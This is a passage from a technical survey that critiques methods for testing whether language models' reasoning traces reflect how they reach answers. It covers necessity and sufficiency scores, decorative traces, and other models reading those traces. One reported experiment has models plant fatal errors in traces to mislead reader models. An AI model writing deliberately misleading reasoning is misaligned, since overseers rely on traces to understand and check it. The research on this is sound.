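With the a steps intact, perturbing d makes no difference. With the a steps perturbed, the reader gets 408 from d and nothing without it, so the sufficiency effect is 1 and d scores ½. The sufficiency half credits d here, which a necessity test would have missed. But d only puts the figures from b1 and b2 on one line. If the b steps had come first as separate lines, b2 would have scored ½ and both a steps would have scored 0.

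Zhao and colleagues change numbers instead of removing them, which can give b2 credit in another way. If b2 becomes "24 × 7 = 170", a reader that uses the later sum answers 410, so b2 has a necessity effect of 1 and scores ½, but if the reader uses the first sum, it still answers 408 and b2 scores 0.

### Steps that are enough only as a group

These results follow from which sets of steps the score tests. The necessity half tests the set containing the step and everything before it, and the sufficiency half tests the step alone. If we delete steps instead of perturbing them, a step that raises the probability of the answer from 0 to 1 in either half is a necessary element of a sufficient set, so it passes the NESS test. A step can also pass because of a set that neither half tests, as b1 and b2 do because of {b1, b2}. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence that a step could contribute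 to the answer, but a score of zero is poor evidence that it couldn't.

Zhao and colleagues write that a step can matter by being necessary, sufficient or both, which resembles the courts' rule that a condition is a cause if it is either one. Like that rule, the score credits both campfires. If the fires are two lines of a trace, the first scores 1, because nothing comes before it and both tests show its full effect, and the second scores ½. The courts' rule counts none of the three drops of poison as a cause. The score does slightly better, but only because the drops come in order. The second drop scores ½ because it completes a lethal dose, while the first and third score 0, though all three drops are alike.

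Long traces probably contain many groups of this kind, because a second derivation usually takes several sentences. Zhao and colleagues score each sentence separately. We could improve the test by scoring blocks of consecutive sentences, keeping each block intact while perturbing what comes before it. This would find {b1, b2}. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,440 such blocks, which would take many runs but far fewer than testing every possible subset. The test would still miss routes whose steps are scattered through the trace, and we would have to check which sentences in a successful block were needed.

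The score can also credit a step that the NESS test does not. In the trace with the false correction m ("17 × 4 = 78") and the line r that withdraws it, m changes the answer from 408 to 418. Its necessity effect is therefore −1, and it scores ½ because the score uses the absolute value. Then r restores 408 and correctly scores ½ too. Crediting m is reasonable if we want to know what the model read, but m is not part of the reason it answered 408.

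The 60% figure for Qwen3.6-35B may therefore overstate the share of steps that the model didn't use. Some of those steps may be half of a backup route to the answer, and others may be early steps that the model used only later. On any problem that the model could solve with no trace, every step would score near zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate and may not capture all causal pathways. They call low-scoring steps "decorative", but the score can't establish that the model didn't use them.

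### What survives when the low-scoring steps are gone

If the low-scoring steps are dispensable, removing them should have little effect on a model's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps in each trace by score, removed some of them, and gave the model what was left. With Nemotron3-Super-120B on MATH, removing up to half of the steps, lowest-scoring first, preserved most of the accuracy. Removing 70% reduced accuracy somewhat more. When they removed the highest-scoring steps first, accuracy fell quickly.

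In the multiplication, a1, b1, b2 and c all score zero, so a careless choice among them could remove a1 and b1 together and break both routes. If real traces contained many steps like a1, removing the lower-scoring half should have done more damage than it did, unless the models could fill the gaps themselves. The experiment therefore puts a limit on how often the score overlooks steps that the answer depends on.

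It can't distinguish unused steps from spare ones, because a model can do without either. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about a rival method of shortening traces, saying that text a model can do without may still have had a causal role.

They also took 300 traces for MATH problems from Nemotron3-Nano-30B, removed the lower-scoring half of each, and fine-tuned the model on what remained. For comparison, they trained it on traces shortened by a program that drops unimportant words, and on concise traces it had produced after seeing concise examples.

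| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| Unimportant words dropped | 84% | 686 | 76% | 308 |
| Concise traces | 79% | 496 | 79% | 324 |
| Low-scoring steps removed | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |

Tokens are the words and word fragments a model reads and writes. The paper gives the saving on MATH as 66%, but 488 is two-thirds of 732, so the saving is one-third. Still, the score identifies steps that a model can learn to leave out without losing accuracy, which is a practical success whatever it implies about faithfulness.

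### Requiring both instead of either

A sufficiency test can also make a score stricter. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* adapts three probabilities that the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined for causes in general. Here, y is the correct answer, and A is the answer the model gave. A_S is the answer the model would give with the trace S. S′ is a version of S in which an incorrect alternative replaces one step and a model rewrites everything after it.

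probability of sufficiency = P(A_S = y | A ≠ y, with other reasoning or none)

probability of necessity = P(A_S′ ≠ y | A = y, with trace S)

probability of necessity and sufficiency = P(A_S = y and A_S′ ≠ y)

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a model that answered incorrectly would have answered correctly if given the trace S. The probability of necessity is the chance that a model that answered correctly would have answered incorrectly if the step had been changed. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the chance that the model would answer correctly with the trace and incorrectly with the step changed.

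The last probability requires both sufficiency and necessity, so it can't exceed P(A_S′ ≠ y), the chance that the model fails once the step has changed. A step with a good backup therefore scores low however sufficient it is, and this measure can't credit a step that the corresponding necessity test missed. Zhao and colleagues instead average the two effects, so a step can get credit for sufficiency alone.

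In practice, the method tests sufficiency once, for the whole trace. If the trace leads to the correct answer, its sufficiency counts as 1, and otherwise the procedure stops. For each step, another model then writes k alternative continuations that avoid the original content, and a validation model scores them for coherence as well as correctness. The estimate for the step is

1 − (1/k) Σ V(S′ᵢ)

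where V is the validation score of each continuation. The procedure keeps the step if this exceeds a threshold.

Zhao and colleagues object that this amounts to their necessity effect and neglects "or" steps, because the earlier steps stay in place. The multiplication example supports their objection. When we replace b1, the a steps are still there, and the continuation only has to add 340 and 68. So b1 and b2 both get an estimate of 0.

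The procedure works well for shortening traces. On traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 500 MATH problems, it cut the average length from 29.7 steps to 6.1, while accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.6%. But the procedure is given the correct answer, so that gain doesn't show how a model would do on new questions. Showing a model a few shortened traces as examples is a fairer test. With these examples, DeepSeek-V3 scored 96.2% on the same benchmark, compared with 93.2% with ordinary examples, and used less than a quarter of the tokens.

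Fine-tuning on 1,229 shortened traces gave more mixed results. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 76.4% to 78.2% on MATH, with less than half as many steps. Training it on the original traces raised it to 81.6%, so some of the removed text was apparently useful for training. For another small model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the shortened traces worked much better, at 86.7% compared with 59.8%.

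All three probabilities concern the correct answer. This suits a method for making reasoning shorter and more accurate, but not one for explaining the model's own answer. Suppose the trace contains a1, a2 and m but not r, and the reader answers 418. Its reasoning fully accounts for that answer, and m is the step we would most like to identify. But the procedure stops before scoring any step because the trace doesn't lead to the correct answer, 408. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by measuring the probability of whatever answer the model gave.

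### Necessity and sufficiency rank factors differently

The choice between the two tests would hardly matter if they nearly always agreed. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how far the tests agree on factors in a model's input, rather than steps in its trace. In one task, a model read a client's profile with 18 fields, such as age and financial goals, and chose one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt that contained three or four suspicious passages, such as a request for illegal advice. In both tasks, the model also reported which three factors had influenced it most.

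To score necessity, the researchers changed one factor and recorded how often the model's decision changed. To score sufficiency, they kept that factor, removed the other changeable information, and recorded how often the decision stayed the same. They ran each test three times per factor, on 100 clients and 100 prompts. The eight models came from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, and four of them were GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort.

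They then ranked the three named factors by each score and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order was always the same, and 0 means there was no relation. Across models, the average correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 for choosing advisors and from 0.38 to 0.87 for rating prompts. Some of the disagreement must come from coarse measurement, because three runs allow only four possible scores and each ranking has only three places. But the gap between the two tasks suggests that the relation also depends on how the factors combine.

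The order in which Claude Sonnet 5 named the factors correlated with their necessity at 0.57 in both tasks. Its correlation with their sufficiency was 0.27 in the advisor task and 0.70 in the prompt task. Someone who measured only necessity would miss this difference and think the explanations were equally good in both tasks.

In the advisor task, changing one of the named factors changed the recommendation 58% of the time on average, while keeping one and hiding the other 17 preserved it only 26% of the time. Most of these factors seem to work as "and" conditions. Pawar and colleagues keep one factor at a time, so if a client's age and assets together settled the choice, neither would score well for sufficiency, just as b1 and b2 don't when we test them separately.

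## When does the sufficiency of a single step count against a trace?

The True-Thinking Score gives a step credit if the step is enough to produce the model's answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Abhinaba Basu and Pavan Chakraborty, March 2026) instead counts this kind of sufficiency against the trace. If a model can reach its answer from any single sentence of its trace, Basu and Chakraborty infer that it wasn't combining the sentences, and they treat this as a sign that the trace is decorative.

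### One score from two tests

Basu and Chakraborty split each trace into sentences. They remove each sentence in turn and ask for the answer again, show each sentence alone, and shuffle the sentences into a random order three times. A trace of n sentences therefore takes 2n + 3 queries. The tests need only text input and output, so they work on commercial models, at a cost of $1–2 per model per task.

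Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that recover the answer alone. The score, which they call step-level reasoning capacity, is

necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

It reaches 1 only if every sentence is necessary and none is enough alone. The shuffle test is not part of it.

They tested 16 models on up to six tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), sorting news by topic, and answering medical, common-sense and science questions. Three of the models gave these results:

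| Model and task | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score | Answers changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.000 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 | 2.5% |
| o4-mini, reviews | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.869 | 91% |
| o4-mini, mathematics | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 | 84% |
| Kimi-K2.5, mathematics | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 | 1.5% |

For GPT-5.4 on mathematics, the score is 0.088 × (1 − 0.803) = 0.017. For o4-mini, it is 0.875 × (1 − 0.017) = 0.860. Since one minus sufficiency is never more than 1, the score can't exceed necessity. Sufficiency can therefore only lower the score, although a sufficiency test could have been used to credit steps that deletion misses.

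To sort the results, they also told the models to answer 100 questions per task immediately, and compared accuracy with and without a trace. They call a model's performance on a task "genuine reasoning" if the trace raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points and necessity is above 20%. If the trace helps that much but necessity is 20% or less, they call it "scaffolding". If neither figure is above 20, they call it "decoration". Of 22 combinations of model and task, seven were genuine reasoning, six were scaffolding and nine were decoration.

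### A trace worth 94 points

Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the grade-school problems with a trace and 2% without one, yet removing one sentence from the trace changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the model benefits from the structure of the trace rather than its content. In their view, people can trust such a model's answers but not its explanations, because the particular steps are arbitrary.

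Redundancy could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model can do one calculation in its head but not two, and has to work out how many pens are left when a shop with 3 boxes of 12 sells 6. It writes:

- 3 × 12 = 36
- 36 − 6 = 30
- So 30 pens are left.

The model fails without the trace. If we delete any one line, the model can still get 30 from the other two. Each line is also enough alone, since the model can subtract 6 from 36 unaided. So necessity is 0%, sufficiency is 100%, and the order doesn't matter. By the rules above, the trace is scaffolding, although the model depends entirely on the content of the lines.

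To decide between the two explanations, a test would need to keep the layout and replace the content, for example with calculations of the same length from another problem. If Kimi still solved 96% of the problems, the layout would explain its success. Shuffling can't separate the two explanations because it leaves every number in the text.

The 94-point gain may be partly a measurement error. Without a trace, Kimi was right only 3% of the time on the film reviews, and when Basu and Chakraborty tried three stricter formats for the instruction, it was right 0% of the time on both tasks. They take this as proof that the model "genuinely cannot" answer without its steps. But random guessing on the two-way review question would be right about half the time, so a score of zero suggests that the model mostly returned no usable answer. According to Kimi's documentation, developers can switch this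 model's thinking on or off. If thinking was on and the reply had a tight length limit, the model could have reached the limit before it answered.

The sufficiency result supports the same conclusion. The prompt for that test includes the problem and one sentence of the trace, out of an average of 5.5, so it differs from the no-trace prompt mainly by that sentence. It is hard to believe that almost any one sentence, including the opening one, raises accuracy from 2% to around 90%. Kimi could probably solve many of these problems without the trace, which would explain the low necessity without scaffolding or redundancy.

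### When a missing answer looks like reasoning

The figures for o4-mini, the paper's best example of genuine reasoning, have a similar problem. Given a review and one sentence about it, o4-mini repeated its original answer 1.6% of the time, whereas random guessing would match it 50% of the time. If about nine in ten of its replies were empty or unreadable, and Basu and Chakraborty counted those as changed answers, we would expect roughly the results in the table: high necessity, almost no sufficiency, and high sensitivity to order. They ran o4-mini through a Microsoft service whose content filter led them to avoid the reviews in another experiment. A filter can't easily explain the mathematics results, but a length limit could, because o4-mini writes hidden reasoning before it replies and could use up the limit.

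This is an inference from the numbers, but the same paper shows how much such errors can matter. The program that extracted the models' answers on news topics at first picked up category names from the middle of the text. Correcting that error changed Claude Opus's measured accuracy from 27% to 86% and its necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

Other measurements also disagree with the high necessity figures. Basu and Chakraborty report necessity of 91% to 93% on GSM8K for two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* deleted 698 steps, one at a time, from DeepSeek-R1's own traces for GSM8K problems, and none of the deletions changed the answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, 11 of 248 deletions (4.4%) changed the answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, report necessity of 80% on the same benchmark for what appears to be the same model.

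The two papers by Basu and Chakraborty also disagree. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports a necessity on GSM8K of 55% for Qwen3-0.6B and 5% for Qwen3-8B, while *ICE* reports 8% and 85%. *ICE* averages over random groups of steps, so the figures needn't match, but that doesn't explain why the order of the models reverses. Basu and Chakraborty's main conclusion is that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes models use their steps. This conclusion depends on these high figures, so it is weakly supported.

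### The argument from a thousand routes

Basu and Chakraborty consider whether low necessity could mean that a model has several good routes to its answer. They argue, in part, that a trace with k independent routes has a necessity of at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity on the reviews was 0.1%, or 1/1,000, so they infer that redundancy would require at least 1,000 routes, which is implausible.

The calculation reverses the inequality. If necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1/necessity, so a necessity of 1/1,000 is compatible with any number of routes up to 1,000, including two.

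The trace for 17 × 24 has a necessity of zero with only two routes, because no single step in it is necessary. On Basu and Chakraborty's reading, a necessity of zero would require infinitely many routes. A trace with only one route can also have low necessity. If it has four indispensable steps and 96 lines of filler, its necessity is 4%, which on their reading would mean at least 25 routes.

Their other, better argument is that if each sentence is enough to recover the answer, the model isn't combining information from several sentences along any route and is more likely to be matching a single cue to an answer. They add that shuffling the sentences should disrupt at least some routes if the model followed them in order, but it changed GPT-5.4's answers on the reviews only 0.1% of the time.

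High sufficiency is evidence against one kind of redundancy, in which a trace contains several routes to the answer and each route needs more than one step. In the multiplication example, both routes take two steps and no single step is enough, so a trace full of such routes would have low necessity and low sufficiency. But in the pens example, every line in a chain of calculations is enough, because the model can do the small amount of work that remains. A single cue can also be a good reason for an answer. One review in the study reads "very, very slow", and GPT-5.4 wrote several sentences about it, each of which supports the answer "negative". Each of those sentences could be enough alone and still have contributed, like the two campfires that destroyed the hunting lodge.

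To see what the score does with such cases, suppose a trace gives each route in one line: d is "24 × 17 = 240 + 168" and e is "17 × 24 = 340 + 68". The reader can add but not multiply, except in the last row:

| Trace | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 and a2 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| a1, a2, b1, b2 and the useless line c | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| d and e | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| all five lines, reader has memorized the answer | 0% | 100% | 0 |

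Checking the result by a second method lowers the score from 1 to 0. The last two rows have identical results, although only one of the two readers needs the trace.

An experiment with artificial tasks suggests that redundancy affects real models' scores. Basu and Chakraborty wrote 100 reviews with a single keyword and 100 with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. For three models that they had classed as decorative, necessity was 3% to 18% on the first set and 28% to 35% on the second. They conclude that conflicting cues make the models reason, but a model that read its trace the same way both times could also produce this difference. Removing any one sentence leaves the answer unchanged when all the sentences support it, but can change the answer when they disagree.

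They also measured attention, which is roughly how much weight a model gives to each part of the text as it computes its answer. They expected attention to the trace to fall more sharply between the early and late layers when the reasoning was decorative. In Qwen3-8B it fell by 35% on the reviews, where necessity was 15%, and by only 23% on mathematics, where necessity was 5%. So attention fell less in the task where single sentences mattered less. Redundancy in the trace would explain this, but attention doesn't prove that the model used the trace, and *ICE* contradicts the 5% figure.

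### For one step, against the others

*ICE* mainly studies explanations that pick out important words in the input, and there Basu and Chakraborty count sufficiency in an explanation's favour. In their example, a model gives the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left it gives 0.72, and with an empty review 0.50. The two words therefore preserve

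(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79%

of the effect, which supports the claim that the model relied on them. Pawar and colleagues likewise count it in favour of a model's explanation if a factor it named is enough to preserve the decision.

These uses of sufficiency answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. If one sentence is enough for the answer, that is evidence that the sentence could have produced it. It also shows that the model could have reached the answer without the other sentences, but not that it ignored them. The step-level score averages over all the sentences, so when many of them are good reasons for the answer, each one lowers the score of the whole trace.

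The step-level score also doesn't subtract a baseline measured without the step. On the reviews, writing a trace changed the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 by −1 point, Claude Opus by −5 and GPT-OSS-120B by +6. These models could evidently judge a review without writing a trace, and the sufficiency prompt includes the review. Their sufficiency of 91% to 99% is about what we would expect if the added sentence had no effect.

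### Why one step was enough, and how to find out

A single step may be enough because it states the answer. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, DeepSeek-R1 has to find a + b when the domain of log x² is x < a or x > b. The first of its 86 steps establishes that x can be anything except 0, so a and b are both 0, and the rest revisit this result in about a dozen ways. The control is to mask the answer wherever it appears and leave the working in place. If the step is then no longer enough, the reader was copying the answer. In that case, the step's sufficiency doesn't count against the remaining steps, since the model may well have used them to reach the answer before writing it down.

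A single step may also be sufficient because the model can answer without any trace. The same paper describes a problem about seating people in a circle, with a trace of 141 steps. The first step only sets up the method, yet it was enough to get the right answer, so the model given that step must have done the calculation itself. To detect this, researchers should run the same prompt with no step, and again with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and count missing answers separately from wrong ones. If the model does equally well in these runs and with the real step, the sufficiency test provides no evidence about whether it used the step, though it may still have used its trace when it had one.

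If the step is still sufficient when the answer is masked, and the model does badly without a trace, the step is probably one of several real alternatives. To check this, one can delete the alternatives together. With d and e both gone, the reader has nothing to add, and restoring either line brings back 408. Planting an error is less useful here, because the answer can still come from a correct alternative elsewhere in the trace. Saffarini, in *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, calls a trace decorative if an error in one step leaves the answer unchanged even though the model can repeat the corrupted reasoning on demand. About a fifth of trials with eleven leading models met this definition. The repetition shows that the model can follow the faulty text, but it doesn't rule out that the answer came from a correct alternative.

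Choosing which steps to delete together is difficult in a long trace. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, offer a way to narrow the search. They divide the information that two pieces of text carry about the answer into four parts: what both contain (redundant), what only the first contains, what only the second contains (each unique), and what appears only when we combine them (synergistic). Lines d and e are redundant, while a1 and a2 are largely synergistic. For each step, they compare its text with everything before it and calculate

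redundant − η × max(unique to the step, synergistic)

where η is a weight of at least 1. A positive result means that the step mostly repeats information already present. On a benchmark with labelled redundant steps, this was over 10 percentage points more accurate than measures based on similar wording or on total information gained.

Halder and colleagues want shorter traces, so they count a second derivation as repetitive, just as they do a plain restatement. Their index describes the information in the text and doesn't test how the model used it. But a high value marks where deleting a single step is most likely to mislead, and those steps are the ones to delete as a group. Like the True-Thinking Score, the index would have to cover blocks of steps to detect a second derivation spread over several lines.

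## What does it show if another model reaches the same answer from the trace?

Tests in which a model rereads its own trace are hard to interpret when the model can answer without it. One way around this is to give the trace from one model (the writing model) to a different model (the reading model), which tries to answer from it. Chowdhury and Manocha's minimal cores passed a test of this kind.

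### Running the test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the writing model the question, and keep its trace and its answer y, whether or not y is correct.
2. Remove every statement of the answer from the trace.
3. Give the reading model the edited trace T, usually with the question, and ask for an answer several times.
4. Ask the reading model the same question without a trace.
5. Compare how often it gives y in the two cases.

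The result is the difference

P(reader answers y | question, T) − P(reader answers y | question, no trace)

where the second term is the no-trace baseline. A reader that gives y 80% of the time with the trace and 75% without it has gained very little from the text. If the baseline is 5%, most of those answers depend on the trace. A reader that can't solve the problem alone therefore gives a cleaner test, because it has no hidden route of its own. The toy reader, which can add but not multiply, suits the multiplication trace perfectly. But a reader can also be too weak. One that couldn't add would fail on the same trace, and the fault would be the reader's.

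Extra text might help a model by giving it more room to compute, whatever the words are. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) controls for this in models rereading their own traces. The researchers replaced each trace with five traces of similar length from other questions and measured the probability of the original answer. On average, that probability fell for every model, so the content mattered. The same control would work when a different model reads the trace.

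Investigators also have to decide whether the reader sees the question. Hiding it prevents the reader from working out the answer directly from the question, but it can make a good trace unusable. From "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68" alone, the toy reader can't tell whether to add the two, which gives 17 × 24 = 408, or subtract them, which gives 17 × 16 = 272. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* treats whether a trace is complete as separate from whether the writing model used it. A trace is complete if it contains everything in the question that bears on the answer. A trace can omit much of the question and still be what the writing model used, since that model could also see the question.

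### Why a shared mistake is better evidence

Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, argue that agreement on wrong answers is more informative than agreement on right ones. Both models may have reached the right answer independently, but coincidence is less likely when the second model gives the same wrong answer as the model that wrote the trace.

As an invented example, suppose a reader that follows the trace always gives the writer's answer. If the reader would get the right answer on its own 70% of the time, agreement on that answer multiplies the odds that it followed the trace by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If it would give a particular wrong answer on its own only 5% of the time, agreement on that answer multiplies the odds by 20.

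The factor of 20 holds only if the models make independent mistakes, but their mistakes are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another, with no shared trace. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

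This changes the arithmetic a good deal. Suppose the reader alone fails on 80% of the questions that the writer got wrong, and picks the writer's wrong option in 60% of those failures. It would then share the writer's mistake 48% of the time without seeing any trace, and agreement would multiply the odds by only about two. A shared mistake is still better evidence than a shared success, but only against a baseline measured for that pair of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports how much the baseline can vary. On a set of graduate-level science questions, its index of shared wrong answers ran from 0.021 to 0.465 across four pairs. (The index also counts cases in which only one model was wrong, so it isn't comparable with Kim and colleagues' percentages.)

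Questions with open numerical answers are better for this purpose than multiple choice, because there are far more ways to be wrong.

### Medical calculations

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, used questions of that sort. Each of their 100 items from the benchmark MedCalc-Bench consists of a patient's notes and a request for a clinical value, and only an exact match counts. They tested five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They gave one model's trace to a second model in place of its own reasoning, then asked the second model for its answer. Beforehand, they had OpenAI's o4-mini delete any sentence that directly stated the answer, without rewording the rest. They also tried composite traces, which several models wrote together one sentence at a time.

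Average agreement between pairs of models rose from a baseline of 25% to 66% when they shared a trace. This average includes pairs in which both models only read the trace and pairs in which one of them wrote it. Pairs that included the writer agreed more often.

Pal and colleagues report that the models also converged on wrong answers, and their accuracy figures show that this was common. With every kind of trace, the five models' average accuracy was at most 41%. Two models can't share a correct answer more often than they are correct on average, so at 66% agreement, they must have agreed on the same wrong answer in at least 25% of all cases. That matches the baseline agreement rate for right and wrong answers combined. Shared habits alone are unlikely to explain this, since the models had the same habits at baseline.

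The traces could also make a good reader less accurate. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the questions right with no trace and 24% after reading the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces. Agreement can rise without accuracy improving. When Pal and colleagues trained another small model by reinforcement learning, agreement among the readers of its traces rose from 11% to 39%, while their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

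They measured accuracy with the stated answers left in as well as with them removed, which gives an idea of how much the readers were copying. For the two smallest readers, the results with three good writers were:

| Trace written by | 1.5B reader, full trace | 1.5B reader, answers removed | 7B reader, full trace | 7B reader, answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no trace) | 10% | 10% | 18% | 18% |
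| GPT-OSS-20B | 39% | 26% | 40% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B | 41% | 34% | 40% | 37% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | 31% | 40% | 40% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter reader gained 29 points on average from full traces and 20 from edited ones, so about a third of its gain depended on the stated answer. The 7-billion-parameter reader did equally well with either version. With 100 questions, a difference of a few points means little, but the pattern is plausible because a weaker reader depends more on the trace to finish the calculation. This complicates the test, since a weak reader also has the cleanest baseline.

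Removing the answer while keeping the reasoning can be hard because the final step of a calculation often produces the answer. An instruction to delete answers but keep reasoning doesn't specify what to do with "340 + 68 = 408". Masking the number everywhere is stricter, but it would also hide a 408 that appeared for another reason.

### Copying the answer or carrying on the work

Another approach is to leave the answer in the trace and test whether the reader succeeds before reaching it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided each trace into ten parts and gave readers the first part, then the first two, and so on. At each point, they made the reader answer immediately in one test and let it continue reasoning first in another. They took the majority answer from five attempts in each test.

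Three models wrote traces and four weaker models read them, making twelve writer-reader pairs. Reasoning alone, the writers solved 70% to 84% of AIME problems and the readers solved 16% to 46%. When the readers were given the complete trace, their accuracy was on average within 0.2 percentage points of the writers'. Anyone who tested only complete traces would conclude that the reasoning had transferred almost perfectly.

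The partial traces suggest that the near-perfect result with forced answers was mostly copying. Cheng and colleagues took the runs in which the writer was right and the reader got the answer at some point, and checked where the reader first got it. When readers had to answer at once, 94.5% of these first successes came at or after the point where the correct answer appeared in the text. When readers could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point, so they could often finish the work themselves.

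The 94.5% is probably too high and the 88.1% too low, because Cheng and colleagues' method dates some appearances of the answer too early. They counted the answer as having appeared once the right integer occurred as a standalone number anywhere in the trace. AIME answers lie between 0 and 999, so that integer will sometimes turn up by accident in the middle of a calculation.

A more serious weakness of the 88.1% figure is that the readers could solve some of the problems without help. Cheng and colleagues therefore separately analysed 494 cases in which the reader failed without a trace but succeeded with a partial trace that did not yet contain the answer. Another model classified the helpful text as an approach, such as a way of setting up the equations, in 48% of these cases, and as actual progress, such as a derived equation, in 47%. The labels are rough, since they matched the researchers'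 own judgement in 42 of 50 cases checked. Still, these 494 cases are the best evidence in the study that the text conveyed reasoning, because the readers could not copy the answer and had failed to solve the problems on their own.

The two ways of testing make opposite errors. If the second model must answer immediately, it can fail even when the trace contains nearly everything it needs. For example, a model that needs to write out sums can't get 408 from "340" and "68" in one step, so the trace will seem not to have helped until it includes 408. If the model can continue reasoning before it answers, it can succeed even when the trace contains very little, because a single hint may be enough for a capable model to solve the whole problem.

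Copying was less important on the other two benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 64% of the first correct forced answers came before the trace had stated the answer. The readers differed from one another before seeing any of the trace, so much of their success reflects what they already knew. On ZebraLogic, where the answer is a completed grid of who owns what, 40% of the first correct forced answers came before the complete answer appeared. But by the first correct forced answer, the traces had stated 83% of the grid on average, compared with 38% for the readers that continued reasoning. Removing only complete answers from such traces would leave most of the solution in place.

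Cheng and colleagues also tried using agreement among readers to decide when to stop a trace. With forced answers on AIME, stopping as soon as two readers agreed gave an accuracy 27 points below the writer's. Readers of the same unfinished text can evidently agree on an answer that the text doesn't yet support, so agreement between two readers is weaker evidence than agreement with the writer.

### When a trace helps, and when it misleads

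Whether a trace leads another model to the same answer depends on which model reads it. Aggarwal and colleagues gave traces from four writer models to seven reader models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The readers matched the writer's answer on 97% of school-arithmetic questions and 81% of common-sense questions. But the prompt had told the writers to end with their final answer, and the readers received the traces unchanged, so copying could explain most of this agreement.

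When given a correct trace, readers corrected 73% of the arithmetic questions and 64% of the science questions they had got wrong alone. The correction rate depended mostly on the reader. In arithmetic, the average ranged from 49% to 99% across readers, but only from 67% to 73% across writers. No reader was good at everything; Llama-3.1-70B, for example, corrected 99% of its mistakes in arithmetic but 45% in science.

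The repair rates are inconsistent with the agreement rates, though. Falcon3-10B alone failed 688 arithmetic questions that all four writers had solved, and reading the traces corrected 49% of these failures. It must therefore still have disagreed with the writer on about 350 of the benchmark's 1,319 questions, or 27%, yet its reported agreement is 97%. The two figures must come from different replies, perhaps because the repair test used traces without the final line.

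One of the baselines also looks wrong. Without a trace, Gemma3-12B answered 7% of the four-option science questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. It probably failed to return a readable answer most of the time, so its 95% repair rate may mostly measure the trace's effect on the format of its replies.

To find out how traces mislead, Aggarwal and colleagues told each writer to plant a fatal error in its own trace and leave out the final answer. These traces overturned 49% of the readers' correct answers in arithmetic and 28% in science. The rate depended most on the writer. In arithmetic, Phi4-Reasoning's traces overturned 77% and DeepSeek-R1's 15%, largely because DeepSeek-R1 often declined to plant the error and returned a correct trace. Larger readers were not reliably harder to mislead.

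Because readers have no stated answer to copy, this is better evidence that they follow the text. However, Aggarwal and colleagues counted readers as misled whenever they answered wrongly, even if they were only confused. Two people and a model judged 1,000 of the corrupted traces, agreed on 925, and called a quarter of those incoherent. It would be more informative to count how often readers give the specific wrong answer that the planted error leads to.

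### Handing over half a trace

If models of the same family write in a similar way, they might read each other's traces more easily. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Relay*, tested this on 5,000 competition problems. They cut traces at three points and had a smaller model continue from there. They chose the points by log-probability, a running total of how uncertain the writer was about its own words, so a 25% cut comes where a quarter of that total had built up. The readers' accuracy was:

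| Writer and reader | Reader alone | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B to Gemma-1B | 36.3% | 41.8% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-4B to Llama-8B | 47.8% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 63.8% |
| Llama-70B to Gemma-1B | 36.3% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama-70B to Llama-8B | 47.8% | 42.2% | 46.3% | 50.1% |

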